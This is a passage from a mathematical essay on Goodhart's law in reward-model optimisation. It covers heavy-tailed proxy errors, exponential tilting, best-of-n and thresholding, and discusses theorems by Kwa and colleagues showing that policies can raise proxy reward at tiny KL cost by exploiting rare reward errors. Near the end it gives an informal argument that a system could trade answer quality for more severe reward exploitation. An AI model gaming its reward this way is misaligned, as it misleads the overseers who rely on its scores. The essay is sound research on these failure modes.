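where M_b(β) is the base average of exp(βU) when scores above b count as zero weight. As b increases, M_b(β) tends to M(β), so if M(β) is infinite, J grows without limit. For the Pareto distribution with index 2 and β = 0.1, which prices each nat at 10 points of score, J can reach 73 with a cutoff of 200 and 823 with a cutoff of 1,000.

Some single distributions have an infinite J. A Pareto distribution with index 1 has an infinite mean, and its density ratio relative to the base distribution, a Pareto with index 2, is u/2. Its KL divergence from the base is 1 − log 2, or 0.31 nats. Replacing 1% of the base distribution with it gives a KL divergence of at most 0.0031 nats, and the mean is still infinite. Infinitely many distributions therefore have an infinite J, so J cannot be used to rank them.

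Recent papers exclude this case by assumption. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) assumes that M(β) is finite, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires rewards to have an upper limit, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) works with finitely many options. A reviewer could violate the first assumption, and produce a score that has no tilt, just by multiplying sub-scores instead of adding them. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013) note in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions* that the product of two independent exponential variables is heavy-tailed, as is the product of three normal ones.

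Tilting can also reach a limit when scores are light-tailed. *Lower limits and equivalences for convolution tails* uses a critical exponent, above which the moment generating function is infinite. A score with density proportional to exp(−u)/u³ for u above 1 has a critical exponent of 1. The tilt with β = 1 exists and is the Pareto distribution with index 2, which has a mean of 2 and a KL divergence of 0.48 nats. No stronger tilt exists, so an organisation allowed a KL divergence of 1 nat cannot reach that limit by tilting.

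### Moving a little probability a long way

Kwa and colleagues prove a stronger result in their Theorem 1. If the base distribution of the score is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target score and any positive limit on KL divergence, some distribution has an expected score above the target and a KL divergence from the base below the limit.

The construction takes a constant c and a threshold t larger than c. It raises the probability of a score above t to c/t and scales down the probability of all other scores, leaving the relative odds within each group unchanged. Scores above t average more than t, so they contribute more than c/t × t = c to the new expected score.

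For the Pareto with index 2, the base probability of exceeding t is 1/t², so the density ratio above t is ct. Scores above t average 2t, so the expected score rises by about 2c. There are only two density ratios, one for each group, so the KL divergence has two terms:

KL = (c/t) log(ct) + (1 − c/t) log[(1 − c/t)/(1 − 1/t²)].

With c = 10 and t = 10,000, the probability of a score above 10,000 rises from one in 100 million to one in 1,000. This raises the expected score by about 20, with a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats from the base distribution. With t = 1,000,000, the gain is still about 20, but the KL divergence falls to 0.00015 nats. The last two columns of the table show the largest possible gain at the same KL divergence if the base score were exponential with rate 1 or standard normal.

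| Threshold t | New probability above t | KL (nats) | Gain, Pareto | Largest gain, exponential | Largest gain, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 19.8 | 1.52 | 1.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0105 | 20.0 | 0.152 | 0.145 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 20.0 | 0.0175 | 0.0174 |

The proof for other heavy-tailed scores compares the tail with an exponential. For large t, the KL divergence is at most about

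(c/t) × log(1/(1 − F(t))).

For any small positive number a, a heavy tail eventually lies above exp(−a·t), so the logarithm is below a·t and the whole expression is below a·c. Since a can be as small as we like, the divergence tends to zero as t increases. We can therefore choose c to reach the target score, and then choose t large enough to meet the limit on divergence.

This argument uses Kwa and colleagues' definition of heavy tails, which is slightly stronger than the one based on M(β). Foss and colleagues show that the weaker definition, under which M(β) is infinite for every positive β, holds exactly when no decaying exponential bounds the tail. The tail then exceeds exp(−at) at arbitrarily high thresholds, though perhaps not at every high threshold, and the construction can use the thresholds where it does.

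The gain in mean score can even grow while the KL divergence shrinks. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, raising the probability of a score above t to 1/t^0.8 instead of c/t. For the Pareto distribution with index 2, raising it to 1/√t has the same effect. The gain is then 2,000 points for a KL divergence of 0.020 nats at t = 1,000,000, and 200,000 points for 0.0003 nats at t = 10 billion.

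Exponential tilting also fails for a lognormal score, whose moments are all finite, so the infinite variance of the Pareto with index 2 is not the cause. With c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the construction raises the lognormal's mean by 10.8 points with a KL divergence of 0.0009 nats.

### What light tails guarantee

According to Theorem 2 of Kwa and colleagues, when the score is light-tailed, by contrast, a limit on KL divergence also limits the expected score, and the gain in expected score tends to zero as the divergence does.

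Their proof observes that the cheapest way to reach a given mean is an exponential tilt, and then argues by continuity. The Gibbs variational formula gives a more explicit route. For every distribution and every β at which M(β) is finite,

expected score ≤ (KL + log M(β))/β.

With light tails, M(β) is finite for at least one positive β, so a finite KL divergence implies a finite bound. To show that the gain vanishes as the KL divergence tends to zero, we can shift the scores so that their base mean is zero. Then log M(β)/β tends to zero as β does. If β shrinks more slowly than the KL divergence, for example in proportion to its square root, KL/β also tends to zero.

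The Theorem 1 construction fails for light-tailed scores. For an exponential score with rate 1, log(1/(1 − F(t))) equals t, so the KL divergence approaches c nats. With c = 10, a gain of 10 points requires about 10 nats, however high the threshold. For a standard normal score, the logarithm is roughly t²/2 and the KL divergence is roughly ct/2, which is 500 nats at t = 100. Raising the threshold therefore increases the KL divergence needed for the same gain when the score is normal, whereas it reduces it when the score is Pareto.

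### From whole texts to single tokens

Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues shows that the problem remains when a language model chooses one token at a time rather than a distribution over complete texts. Suppose the reward of texts from the base model is heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Then for any reward target and any positive limit on the KL penalty, some token-by-token policy has an expected reward above the target and a KL penalty below the limit.

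The proof first applies the earlier construction to complete texts, multiplying the probability of every text that scores above t by one factor and that of every other text by another. Texts with the same score keep their relative odds, so the KL divergence between the two distributions over texts equals that between the two distributions over scores. The new policy then gives each token its conditional probability under the new distribution over texts, given the tokens so far. The product of these conditional probabilities is the intended probability of the complete text.

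With t = 10,000 and c = 10, the two factors are 100,000 and 0.999. At the start of a typical text, the chance of a score above 10,000 is negligible, so the new policy writes almost exactly as the base model does. But if the base model has a 1% chance of reaching such a score from a partial text, the new policy has a 99.9% chance, because the weights of the two outcomes are 0.01 × 100,000 and 0.99 × 0.999. The divergences at individual tokens add up to 0.0105 nats, or about 0.00002 nats per token in a text of 500 tokens. Kwa and colleagues penalise the divergence averaged over tokens, which is no larger than the total.

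The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text and that choosing a token predictably adds it to the text. It does not cover an agent in an unpredictable environment. Such an agent can change the probabilities of its own actions but not those of the environment's responses, so it may be unable to produce the required distribution over outcomes.

### Scores with a ceiling

Real scores have a maximum, so a tilt always exists, but when that maximum is high, the optimum can still be almost useless as a compromise between score and divergence.

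If we cap scores from the Pareto distribution with index 2 at 10,000, one draw in 100 million from the base distribution reaches the cap. The table shows what happens as the tilt gets stronger.

| β | At the ceiling | Below 100 | Expected score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02% | 99.96% | 4.8 | 0.0025 |
| 0.0015 | 3.1% | 96% | 365 | 0.51 |
| 0.002 | 75% | 16% | 8,385 | 14.9 |
| 0.0025 | 91% | 0.1% | 9,949 | 18.2 |

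The tilt multiplies the ceiling's probability of 10⁻⁸ by exp(10,000β), while ordinary scores keep a total weight of about 1. The two weights are equal at β = log(10⁸)/10,000, or about 0.0018, and a small increase in β then multiplies the ceiling's weight many times. At β = 0.0015, 96% of draws are still ordinary, but at β = 0.0025, nearly all are at the ceiling or just below it.

Raising the ceiling b moves the jump towards β = 0. The jump occurs near β = 2 log(b)/b, which is about 0.00003 when b is one million. Any fixed positive β therefore exceeds this value if the ceiling is high enough. For an exponential score with rate 1, the corresponding value is β = 1 at every ceiling, so tilts with β below 1 barely depend on the ceiling.

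Kwa and colleagues mention that developers often adjust the penalty during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. This can select a tilt in the middle of the jump. At β = 0.0018, the divergence is 7.1 nats, 57% of draws score below 100 and 38% are at the ceiling. The expected score is about 4,200. Conditioning on a score above 34 gives the same KL divergence, but an average score of only 68.

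The Theorem 1 construction still works when scores have a ceiling. Raising the probability of the ceiling score to one in 1,000 increases the expected score by 10 points at a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats, half the gain at the same divergence without a ceiling. How much this matters in practice therefore depends on how far the highest available scores lie above ordinary ones and how rare they are. Both have to be measured for the particular reward model.

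### Soft best-of-n at a fixed β

Soft best-of-n, which picks one of n draws with probability proportional to exp(βU), returns an answer even when no tilt exists. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the distance between soft best-of-n and the tilt, but the bound depends on the variance of exp(βU), which is infinite for heavy-tailed scores.

Even with a ceiling, the bound can require an impractical number of draws. For the Pareto with a ceiling of 10,000 and β = 0.002, it guarantees an error below 0.01 nats only when n is at least about six billion. With n = 10,000, the top score in a typical batch is around 100, so that option's weight is multiplied by only exp(0.2), or about 1.2. The selected option is therefore almost an ordinary draw from the base distribution, whereas the tilt puts 75% of its probability at the ceiling.

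Without a ceiling on scores, soft best-of-n approaches ordinary best-of-n as n grows. The average gap between the two highest Pareto scores is about 0.89√n. The other n − 1 options together have at most (n − 1) × exp(−β × gap) times the weight of the top option. At any fixed β, a gap of order √n makes this bound tend to zero, so the probability of choosing anything but the top option also tends to zero.

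For an exponential score with rate 1, by contrast, the gap between the two highest scores averages 1 at every n. The table shows the probability of choosing the top option in a representative batch. In this batch, the kth highest score is the level that k of the n draws reach on average, which is √(n/k) for the Pareto and log(n/k) for the exponential. Scores in actual batches vary around these values.

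| n | Pareto, β = 0.1 | Exponential, β = 0.5 | Exponential, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 1.6% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 61% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 99.99% | 0.16% | 8.3% |

In the middle column a tilt exists, and the top option matters less as the batch grows to cover the rest of the distribution. The last column is the boundary case, where M(β) first becomes infinite. The weights of the options are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the top option's share is 1 divided by the harmonic number, and it falls very slowly as n grows. The expected score grows like half of log n, reaching 4.9 at n = 10,000, where the top score is 9.2. Soft best-of-n therefore neither converges to a limiting distribution nor collapses to the maximum. At β = 2, the kth-best option's weight is proportional to 1/k², and the top option's share stays near 61% however large the batch is.

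For Pareto scores, β therefore mainly affects how large n must be before the procedure becomes, in practice, ordinary best-of-n. At β = 0.1, this happens between about 1,000 and 100,000 draws. Beyond that range, the only limit on selection is that the density ratio cannot exceed n.

### One large part instead of many small changes

In the previous section's coin-flip example, selecting for a high total shifted every part a little, as a tilt would, but no such tilt exists when the parts are heavy-tailed.

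Instead, a single big jump produces the large total. Foss and colleagues show that, for any fixed number of independent subexponential parts, the probability of a very large total is almost the same as the probability that the largest part is that large. They illustrate the change in behaviour by plotting how two Weibull variables, each with tail exp(−u^α), share a fixed total.

Suppose the two variables sum to 25. With α = 2, the tail is light and each variable is typically within about half a point of 12.5. With α = 1, the variables are exponential and every split is equally likely, so one of them makes up at least 90% of the total in 20% of cases. With α = 0.5, the tail is heavy and this happens in about 69% of cases. A heavy tail falls more and more slowly in relative terms, so adding a point to a variable that is already large reduces the probability less than adding it to a small one.

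Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009), in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations*, describe the whole conditioned sequence. If m subexponential parts sum to more than a high enough x, the m − 1 smallest behave like independent draws from the base distribution. The largest behaves like a draw conditioned on exceeding x, and is equally likely to be in any position. This holds when m is fixed and x increases, and also when m grows, provided x grows fast enough.

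For example, a plan's score might be the sum of ten independent Pareto parts with index 2, so plans score 20 on average. About one plan in ten million scores above 10,000. In nearly all such plans, one part accounts for almost the entire score, and the other nine still average about 2 each. A plan could also score above 10,000 by having two parts above 5,000, but that is more than a million times less likely.

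Best-of-n also gives winners with one large part, because it amounts to conditioning on a score above the runner-up's. Best-of-n and conditioning can therefore still resemble each other, but neither moves all the parts together. As the number of parts grows, any particular part almost always keeps its base distribution, because the large part is probably a different one. Someone who inspected a few parts of a winning plan would probably find nothing unusual.

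If the parts have different tails, the heavier-tailed ones are more likely to make the jump. *The principle of a single big jump* covers parts whose tail probabilities are constant multiples of a common subexponential tail. The probability of a large total is then the sum of those multiples times the common tail, so each part causes the jump with probability proportional to its multiple. For example, doubling a Pareto part with index 2 multiplies its tail probability by 4. In a sum of two such parts, identical except that one has been doubled, the doubled part causes about 80% of very large totals. A part with a much lighter tail has a multiple of zero and almost never causes the jump.

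These results assume independence. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) studies parts that share a random parameter, and gives examples in which the principle holds and one in which it fails. It could fail, for instance, if a reviewer's enthusiasm multiplies all ten ratings of a plan by the same heavy-tailed factor. A very large total would then usually come from a large factor, which raises all ten ratings together.

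When each part of a sum has a maximum value, a large total may require several large parts instead of one. *The fewest-big-jumps principle and an application to random graphs* (2022) covers sums in which one part cannot supply the whole excess, and shows that a fixed number of parts supply it together. If no part can exceed 10,000 and the total has to be 25,000, at least three parts must be large, but the others can stay ordinary. The bounds on scores in real systems are therefore not enough on their own to spread the excess evenly across all the parts, which is the pattern exponential tilting describes.

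*A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* shows that a single big jump can occur without heavy tails. One example is the light-tailed density proportional to exp(−u)/u³. If two parts with this density total d, their exponential factors multiply to exp(−d) however d is divided, so those factors don't affect the split. The parts divide d exactly as two Pareto parts with index 2 would, and when d is large, one of them almost always gets nearly all of it. Tilting can raise the mean of this density only as far as 2. If many such parts must average more than 2, all but one behave like draws from the tilt with mean 2, and the remaining part supplies the excess.

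### Whether training finds these policies

The theorems show that high-scoring distributions exist close to the base, but not that training would reach them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the low-divergence policies are only one family of high-performing policies, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think it more likely that the expected score and the KL divergence would both grow without limit.

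Suppose training on the Pareto score has discovered the top millionth of options, which score 2,000 on average, and the objective subtracts 10 points for each nat of divergence from the base distribution. Producing these options 1% of the time raises the expected score by 20 and adds 0.08 nats of divergence, for a net gain of about 19. Producing them every time raises the expected score by 1,998 and adds 13.8 nats, for a net gain of about 1,860. A process that increases the objective step by step would therefore keep raising their share and move far from the base distribution. If it then discovered still higher scores, both the expected score and the divergence would increase further.

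Another obstacle is that reinforcement learning only reinforces outputs the model has produced, and the policy with t = 10,000 relies on outputs that the base model produces once in 100 million draws. A training run with a million samples would probably never include one unless earlier changes to the model had made them more common.

Other objectives do favour the low-divergence family. Kwa and colleagues consider rewarding a bounded function of the expected score, such as a sigmoid, while penalising divergence. Once the function is near its upper limit, raising the expected score further gains almost nothing, and the best remaining improvement is to reduce the divergence. With a heavy-tailed score, the Theorem 1 construction can do this without lowering the expected score, so near-optimal policies have a KL divergence close to zero.

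The effect on the true value depends on which of these outcomes occurs. If the true value is light-tailed under the base distribution, Theorem 2 applies to it too, so a policy with almost no divergence cannot raise it noticeably, however high the proxy score. A policy with a large divergence could raise or lower the true value, depending on how it is related to the error.

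## What happens to the true value when the proxy is wrong

Because all three selection rules depend only on an option's score, they change how often each score appears, but not the mix of options at that score. Let G(u) be the average true value, under the base distribution, of options with score u. After any of the three rules,

expected true value = average of G(U) over the selected scores.

The rules differ only in the weight they give to each part of this curve. If G keeps rising, stronger selection keeps raising true value. If G levels off at high scores, true value stops rising, and if G falls there, true value declines, even though the score continues to grow.

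### Independent normal value and error

Suppose true value and error are independent normal variables with mean 0. G is then a straight line:

G(u) = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The slope is the share of the score's variance that comes from true value. Because the line is straight, the average true value depends only on the average score, so the same share of the proxy gain becomes true value under every rule. The table uses the common budget of 3.615 nats and a variance of 1 for both V and X, which makes the share one half.

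| Rule | Gain in proxy score | Gain in true value |
|---|---|---|
| Tilting | 3.80 | 1.90 |
| Best-of-100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Top 2.69% | 3.27 | 1.63 |

Tilting on the true value itself would gain 2.69 at this budget, so the error removes 29% of the possible gain. If the error had nine times the variance of the true value, tilting would gain only 0.85, but stronger selection would still always increase the gain.

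The correlation between score and true value is misleading here. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that among options above a threshold it tends to zero as the threshold rises, even though expected true value grows without limit. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. With equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 under the base distribution and about 0.13 among options that score above 10. It falls because the scores of these options all lie close together, while their true values vary about as much as they would if the scores were equal. Raising the threshold by another point would still add about half a point of true value, although someone who studied only the options above the threshold might conclude that the scores had become useless.

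### Conditioning on a high score

An example with two true values shows how the tail of the error changes this result. Suppose half of all plans would succeed (true value 1) and half would fail (true value 0), and a reviewer rates each plan at its true value plus an independent error. A successful plan reaches the threshold t if its error is at least t − 1, while a failing plan needs an error of at least t. The success rate among plans that reach the threshold therefore depends on how much less likely an error of at least t is than an error of at least t − 1.

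| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Pareto error, index 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 73.1% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 73.1% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73.1% | 55.2% |
| 100 | 100% | 73.1% | 50.5% |

The normal error has a standard deviation of 1 and the exponential has rate 1. With Pareto error, a threshold of 2 helps a lot, but plans selected with a threshold of 100 are hardly better than random ones.

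Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa proved general versions of these results in 2023, in the essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* and its technical appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. They reappear as Theorems 5 and 6 in the 2024 paper by Kwa and colleagues. Theorem 5 has four premises:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential.
- For some p greater than 1, t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to zero as t grows.

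The expected true value of options with U ≥ t then tends to its base mean as t grows, which is catastrophic Goodhart for threshold conditioning. The proof also assumes for convenience that V has a probability density, though Kwa and colleagues suspect the result holds without one.

Conditioning multiplies the base density of each true value v by the probability that the error is at least t − v, where t is the threshold. The proof divides the values of v into four regions using a margin h. This margin grows with t, but slowly enough that the error's tail is almost flat between t − h and t + h. For a Pareto error with index 2, a threshold of 10,000 and a margin of 100, the tail probability at either end of that interval differs by about 2% from its value at t.

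If v is below −h, the true value is unusually low, so the error has to exceed t. These options are rare to begin with, and conditioning makes them rarer. Between −h and h, the probability of a large enough error hardly varies with v, so conditioning leaves the distribution of true value almost unchanged. Between h and t − h, the true value and the error both have to be fairly large, which is much less likely than a very large error alone. Above t − h, the true value nearly reaches the threshold by itself, but its tail is lighter than the error's, so this is too rare to matter. Only the range from −h to h contributes in the limit, and as h grows, this range comes to include the whole base distribution.

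Without the fourth premise, the average true value of the selected options can stay above the base mean even when large errors far outnumber large true values. Suppose the error is Pareto with index 2 and the true value is Pareto with index 2.5. Of the options that score above a threshold of 10,000, only about 1% do so because of a large true value. But those few have an average true value of almost 17,000, which raises the overall average to about 167. This average grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the true value has an index of exactly 3, the average tends to 3, which is twice the base mean. It returns to the base mean only if the index is above 3. A funder who backs many top-rated projects could therefore do very well even if nearly all of those ratings are wrong, but someone who can choose only one plan would probably be disappointed.

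If both tails are heavy and equal, a very high score is either almost entirely true value or almost entirely error, with equal probability, so the expected true value is half the score. If V has a sufficiently heavier tail than X, the theorem applies with their roles exchanged, so the mean error returns to its base value and nearly all of the score is true value.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* also considers a true value whose distribution has the same shape as the error's but half the scale, and finds that the true value gains nothing in the limit. This result depends on the type of tail. With Pareto tails of index 2, the true value still causes 20% of very high scores. With tails of the form exp(−√u), it causes only about two in a million scores above 1,000, and the share keeps falling as the threshold rises.

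Theorem 6 covers errors with very light tails. If the true value V and the error X are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to zero, then expected true value grows without limit as the threshold t rises, whatever the tail of V. For any level c, an option with a true value above c + 1 can reach the threshold with an error at least one unit smaller than an option with a true value below c needs. As t grows, the smaller error becomes overwhelmingly more likely than the larger one, so among options that reach the threshold, those above c + 1 eventually outnumber those below c, however rare they were at first. If V has an upper limit, the same argument with smaller steps shows that expected true value approaches that limit, provided that the error's tail falls fast enough over each smaller step, as a normal tail does.

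The condition on the ratio rules out error distributions whose tails fall in jumps. Suppose V is a standard normal and the large errors are exactly 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with probabilities proportional to exp(−x^1.5). At a threshold of 100, nearly all survivors have an error of exactly 100, and their average true value is 0.8. At a threshold of 150, nearly all still have an error of 100, but their average true value is about 50. At 1,000, the average is back to 0.8. The expected true value therefore doesn't converge as the threshold rises, even though the tail eventually falls faster than any exponential.

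Exponential errors don't meet the conditions of either theorem. If the error is exponential with rate 1 and the true value is exponential with rate 2, conditioning on higher and higher proxy values raises the expected true value from 0.5 towards a limit of 1.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* shows that independence also keeps conditioning from doing worse than a random choice. For any fixed error x, the condition U ≥ t requires a true value of at least t − x, which cannot lower the average true value. The same holds for best-of-n and tilting, since each amounts to conditioning on a random threshold. Under these assumptions, "catastrophic" means that selection achieves nothing, so if random plans are harmless, the selected plans are too.

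### Best-of-n and the top of the curve

For best-of-n, it is simpler to plot true value against the quantile of the score. Let Q(q) be the expected true value of options at quantile q. The winner's quantile has density n·q^(n−1), so

expected true value of best-of-n = ∫ Q(q) × n·q^(n−1) dq, with q from 0 to 1.

Gui and colleagues credit this identity to Khalaf and colleagues, and use it to work out what one more draw contributes:

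∫ q^n × (1 − q) dQ(q).

A rise or fall in Q at the quantile q affects the result of an extra draw only if the current winner is below q, which has probability q^n, and the new draw is above q, which has probability 1 − q. So if Q never falls, an extra draw never lowers the expected true value. Gui and colleagues also prove that the expected true value, as a function of n, cannot have more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, one can stop at the first n where another draw no longer helps, because later draws will not help either.

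As n grows, the winner's quantile approaches 1, so the expected true value under best-of-n approaches the value of Q at 1. Gui and colleagues calculate this limit for errors independent of V. They assume that V has a minimum and a maximum, and that values arbitrarily close to the maximum have positive probability. They also assume that the error has a positive density p whose logarithm is reasonably smooth, and that the slope −d log p(x)/dx tends to a limit λ as x grows. Under these assumptions, the limit is the mean of V after exponential tilting with strength λ.

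To see why, compare two explanations of the same extreme rating. If one option has a true value one unit higher than another, it needs one unit less error. That smaller error is more likely by a factor of about exp(λ), so the odds between true values change exactly as they do under a tilt. This gives three cases:

- With normal error, the slope grows without limit and true value reaches its maximum.
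- With Laplace error, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of zero, the slope is 1/b for scale b and true value reaches a plateau. In the example with successful and failing plans, the plateau is 73.1% when b = 1.
- With heavy-tailed errors such as Student t or lognormal ones, the slope tends to zero and true value returns to its base mean.

Normal and Laplace densities are both log-concave, meaning that their logarithms never curve upwards. When the error density is log-concave, expected true value never falls as n increases, whatever the distribution of V. Gui and colleagues prove that this condition can't be weakened, since for any other error density, G falls somewhere for some two-valued V.

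How fast the true value approaches its limit as n grows depends greatly on the error distribution. With Laplace error, it approaches its plateau geometrically fast. With normal error and two possible true values, the failure rate falls more slowly than any power of n. With heavy-tailed error, the true value returns to the base mean, and does so faster when the tails are heavier. In the example with Pareto error of index 2, the success rate is about 57% for best-of-100 and 50.7% for best-of-10,000. Because heavy-tailed error eventually removes any gain, some finite n is best whenever any n improves on random choice. For plans that succeed half the time and Student t errors with 1, 3 and 5 degrees of freedom, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 5, 11 and 22 to 24 respectively. Tripling the size of the errors barely changes the best n but reduces the gain there.

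A small number of heavy-tailed errors is enough to return expected true value to the base mean as n grows. If one rating in a million has a Student t error and the rest have normal errors, the limit is the base mean instead of the maximum. At n = 1,000, however, those rare errors change expected true value by at most 0.1% of the true value's range.

True value can return to its base mean even when the growth of the proxy score is bounded. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that if the tail of the proxy falls at least as fast as exp(−u^θ), up to scale, the expected best-of-n score grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ). The paper concludes that best-of-n then avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. This holds for the proxy score, which stays moderate, but not always for the true value. When θ is below 1, the error can still be heavy-tailed,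 and if it is also independent of a bounded true value and satisfies the conditions above, true value returns to its base mean.

### Exponential tilting

The exponential of a sum is a product, so exp(βU) = exp(βV) × exp(βX). If V and X are independent, M(β) is also a product, and the density ratio splits into two factors:

w = [exp(βV)/M_V(β)] × [exp(βX)/M_X(β)],

where M_V and M_X are the moment generating functions of V and X. After tilting, V and X are still independent, and the distribution of V is its own tilt with strength β. At a given β, true value therefore rises by exactly as much as it would with a perfect proxy.

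Raising the true value V by a given amount takes more KL divergence when the proxy contains an error X, because the total divergence is the sum of the divergences for V and X. In the normal example with equal variances, half of the 3.615 nats comes from shifting the error.

The error also limits how large β can be. With normal error there is no limit, and expected true value tends to its maximum as β grows. With Laplace error of scale b, β must be below 1/b, and as β approaches 1/b, expected true value approaches the mean of V tilted with strength 1/b. With heavy-tailed error, no positive β is possible, so expected true value stays at its base mean. For bounded V, best-of-n has the same limits, because λ, the limiting slope that determines the best-of-n result, is also the exponential rate at which the error's tail falls, and M_X(β) is finite for β below that rate and infinite above it.

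Kwa and colleagues consider the same optimum in Theorem 4. They state that the optimal policy's expected true value grows without limit as the KL penalty coefficient, 1/β, tends to zero, provided that V and X are light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution. They say elsewhere in the paper that the theorem also requires independence.

The theorem requires M(β) to be finite for every β, as it is for normal variables. Independence and light tails do not guarantee this. In the earlier example, the true value is exponential with rate 2 and the error is exponential with rate 1. Both are light-tailed, but the tilt exists only for β below 1. The tilted true value is exponential with rate 2 − β, so its mean rises from 0.5 towards 1. For penalty coefficients of 1 or less, there is no optimal policy. If M(β) is finite for every β, factorisation gives a short proof, because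 the mean of a tilted variable tends to the variable's upper limit as β grows. The printed proof appears to be circular, because one step assumes that expected true value becomes infinite.

When the error is heavy-tailed, the penalised objective has no optimum and hardly constrains true value. In the example with Pareto error, a distribution that produces only successful plans and one that produces only failing plans both have a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the base. The construction from the previous section can raise the expected score of either distribution without limit by adding rare, enormous errors, with almost no extra divergence.

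In a corollary, Kwa and colleagues apply the construction to the base distribution itself. If the true value is light-tailed, it then ends up no higher than under the base model. With the Pareto error, raising the probability of a rating above 10,000 to one in 1,000 increases the success rate by only about 0.000005 percentage points.

Policies at a fixed, larger divergence could use it to produce better plans, though Kwa and colleagues think this unlikely. They imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors in the reward, and how severe those errors are. Once the expected score is high, giving up quality lowers the score only slightly and leaves more divergence available for making the errors more severe. This is an informal argument about incentives, not a theorem.

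The outcome is different if the reviewer's error is the Pareto variable with a ceiling of 10,000 from the previous section. At β = 0.0025, nearly all selected plans have an error at or near the ceiling, but the success rate has risen only from 50% to 50.06%. The only way to raise the score much further is then to choose better plans. Increasing β to 5 adds about 0.9 nats to the divergence of 18.2 nats and raises the success rate to 99.3%. With independent, bounded error, extreme selection eventually maximises true value, but most of the divergence comes from first selecting for large errors.

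### When the error depends on the true value

In a review posted beneath *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the proxy's error is implausible as an independent variable, unrelated to the true value, in the cases people worry about. People choose a proxy because it works in ordinary situations, and in other situations it may be unrelated to what they want or even opposed to it. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of lifelike dolls. An expert can usually judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one written to manipulate the expert. These errors are systematic and concentrated in certain kinds of option.

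The essay acknowledges part of this: more ambitious plans probably have more varied consequences and are also harder to evaluate. It adds that dependence can sometimes help, since a very good plan may be easy to check, as a formal proof is.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a systematic error. A model produces three outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward also responds to a spurious feature that is strongest in the third output, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Average acceptability is 0.743 before optimisation. Tilting raises it to about 0.86 at β = 30, because the second output becomes rare. It is back to its starting value by β = 120 and tends to 0.4 as β grows further. Best-of-100 gives 0.47. The fall doesn't depend on heavy tails, since there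 are only three outputs.

Dependence can also reverse the result for normal variables. If a is the variance of V, b the variance of X and c their covariance, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the share of the score that is true value becomes

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2, the share is −1/6, so each extra point of score lowers true value by a sixth of a point. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that V has a larger variance than X, which rules out a negative share. Under that assumption, a negative covariance can be useful. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score adds 1.25 points of true value, because the reviewer underrates good plans.

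A proxy can be unsafe even if it is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero at every true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value V is a standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. An option with a true value of 10 is rated 10, but such options are so rare that nearly all ratings of 10 come from options with large errors and V between −1 and 1. The true value therefore has a finite limit. By Theorem 6, it would be unlimited if the error were independent of V and light-tailed in the required sense.

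Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1. Among the options with noisy ratings, those with a higher true value need a smaller error to reach a given score, so they make up most of the options with extreme scores. The average true value is 0.56 at a score of 10 and 0.96 at a score of 100, and it approaches 1, the highest true value among these options, as the score increases. The conclusion that unbiasedness is not enough still holds.

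An unbiased proxy can also lead to results worse than a random choice. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a construction that works for any true value with a finite mean and no lower limit. In a simple numerical version, the true value V is standard normal. Options with positive V are rated accurately, while the ratings of those with negative V are off by exp(V²) or −exp(V²), with equal probability. A rating above a million then practically requires V to be below −3.7, and the average V among options rated that highly is about −4.

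That construction uses enormous errors, but normally distributed errors can also push the true value below what random choice would give. In the earlier example of plans that succeed half the time, suppose the reviewer's error has a standard deviation of 1 for successful plans and 2 for failing ones. A successful plan needs an error of 9 standard deviations to be rated 10, but a failing plan needs only 5. Most plans with the highest ratings are therefore failing ones, although failing plans are rated lower on average.

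Random choice has a success rate of 50%. Conditioning on a rating of at least 1 raises it to 62%, but the rate is back to 50% at a threshold of 2 and falls to 6% at a threshold of 4. Tilting multiplies the odds of success by exp(β − 1.5β²), which peaks at β = 1/3 with a success rate of 54%. The rate is 38% at β = 1 and 2% at β = 2. At the same KL divergence of 3.615 nats, the success rate is about 18% with tilting, 16% with conditioning and 11% with best-of-100. With independent normal errors, all three rules would raise the success rate above 50%.

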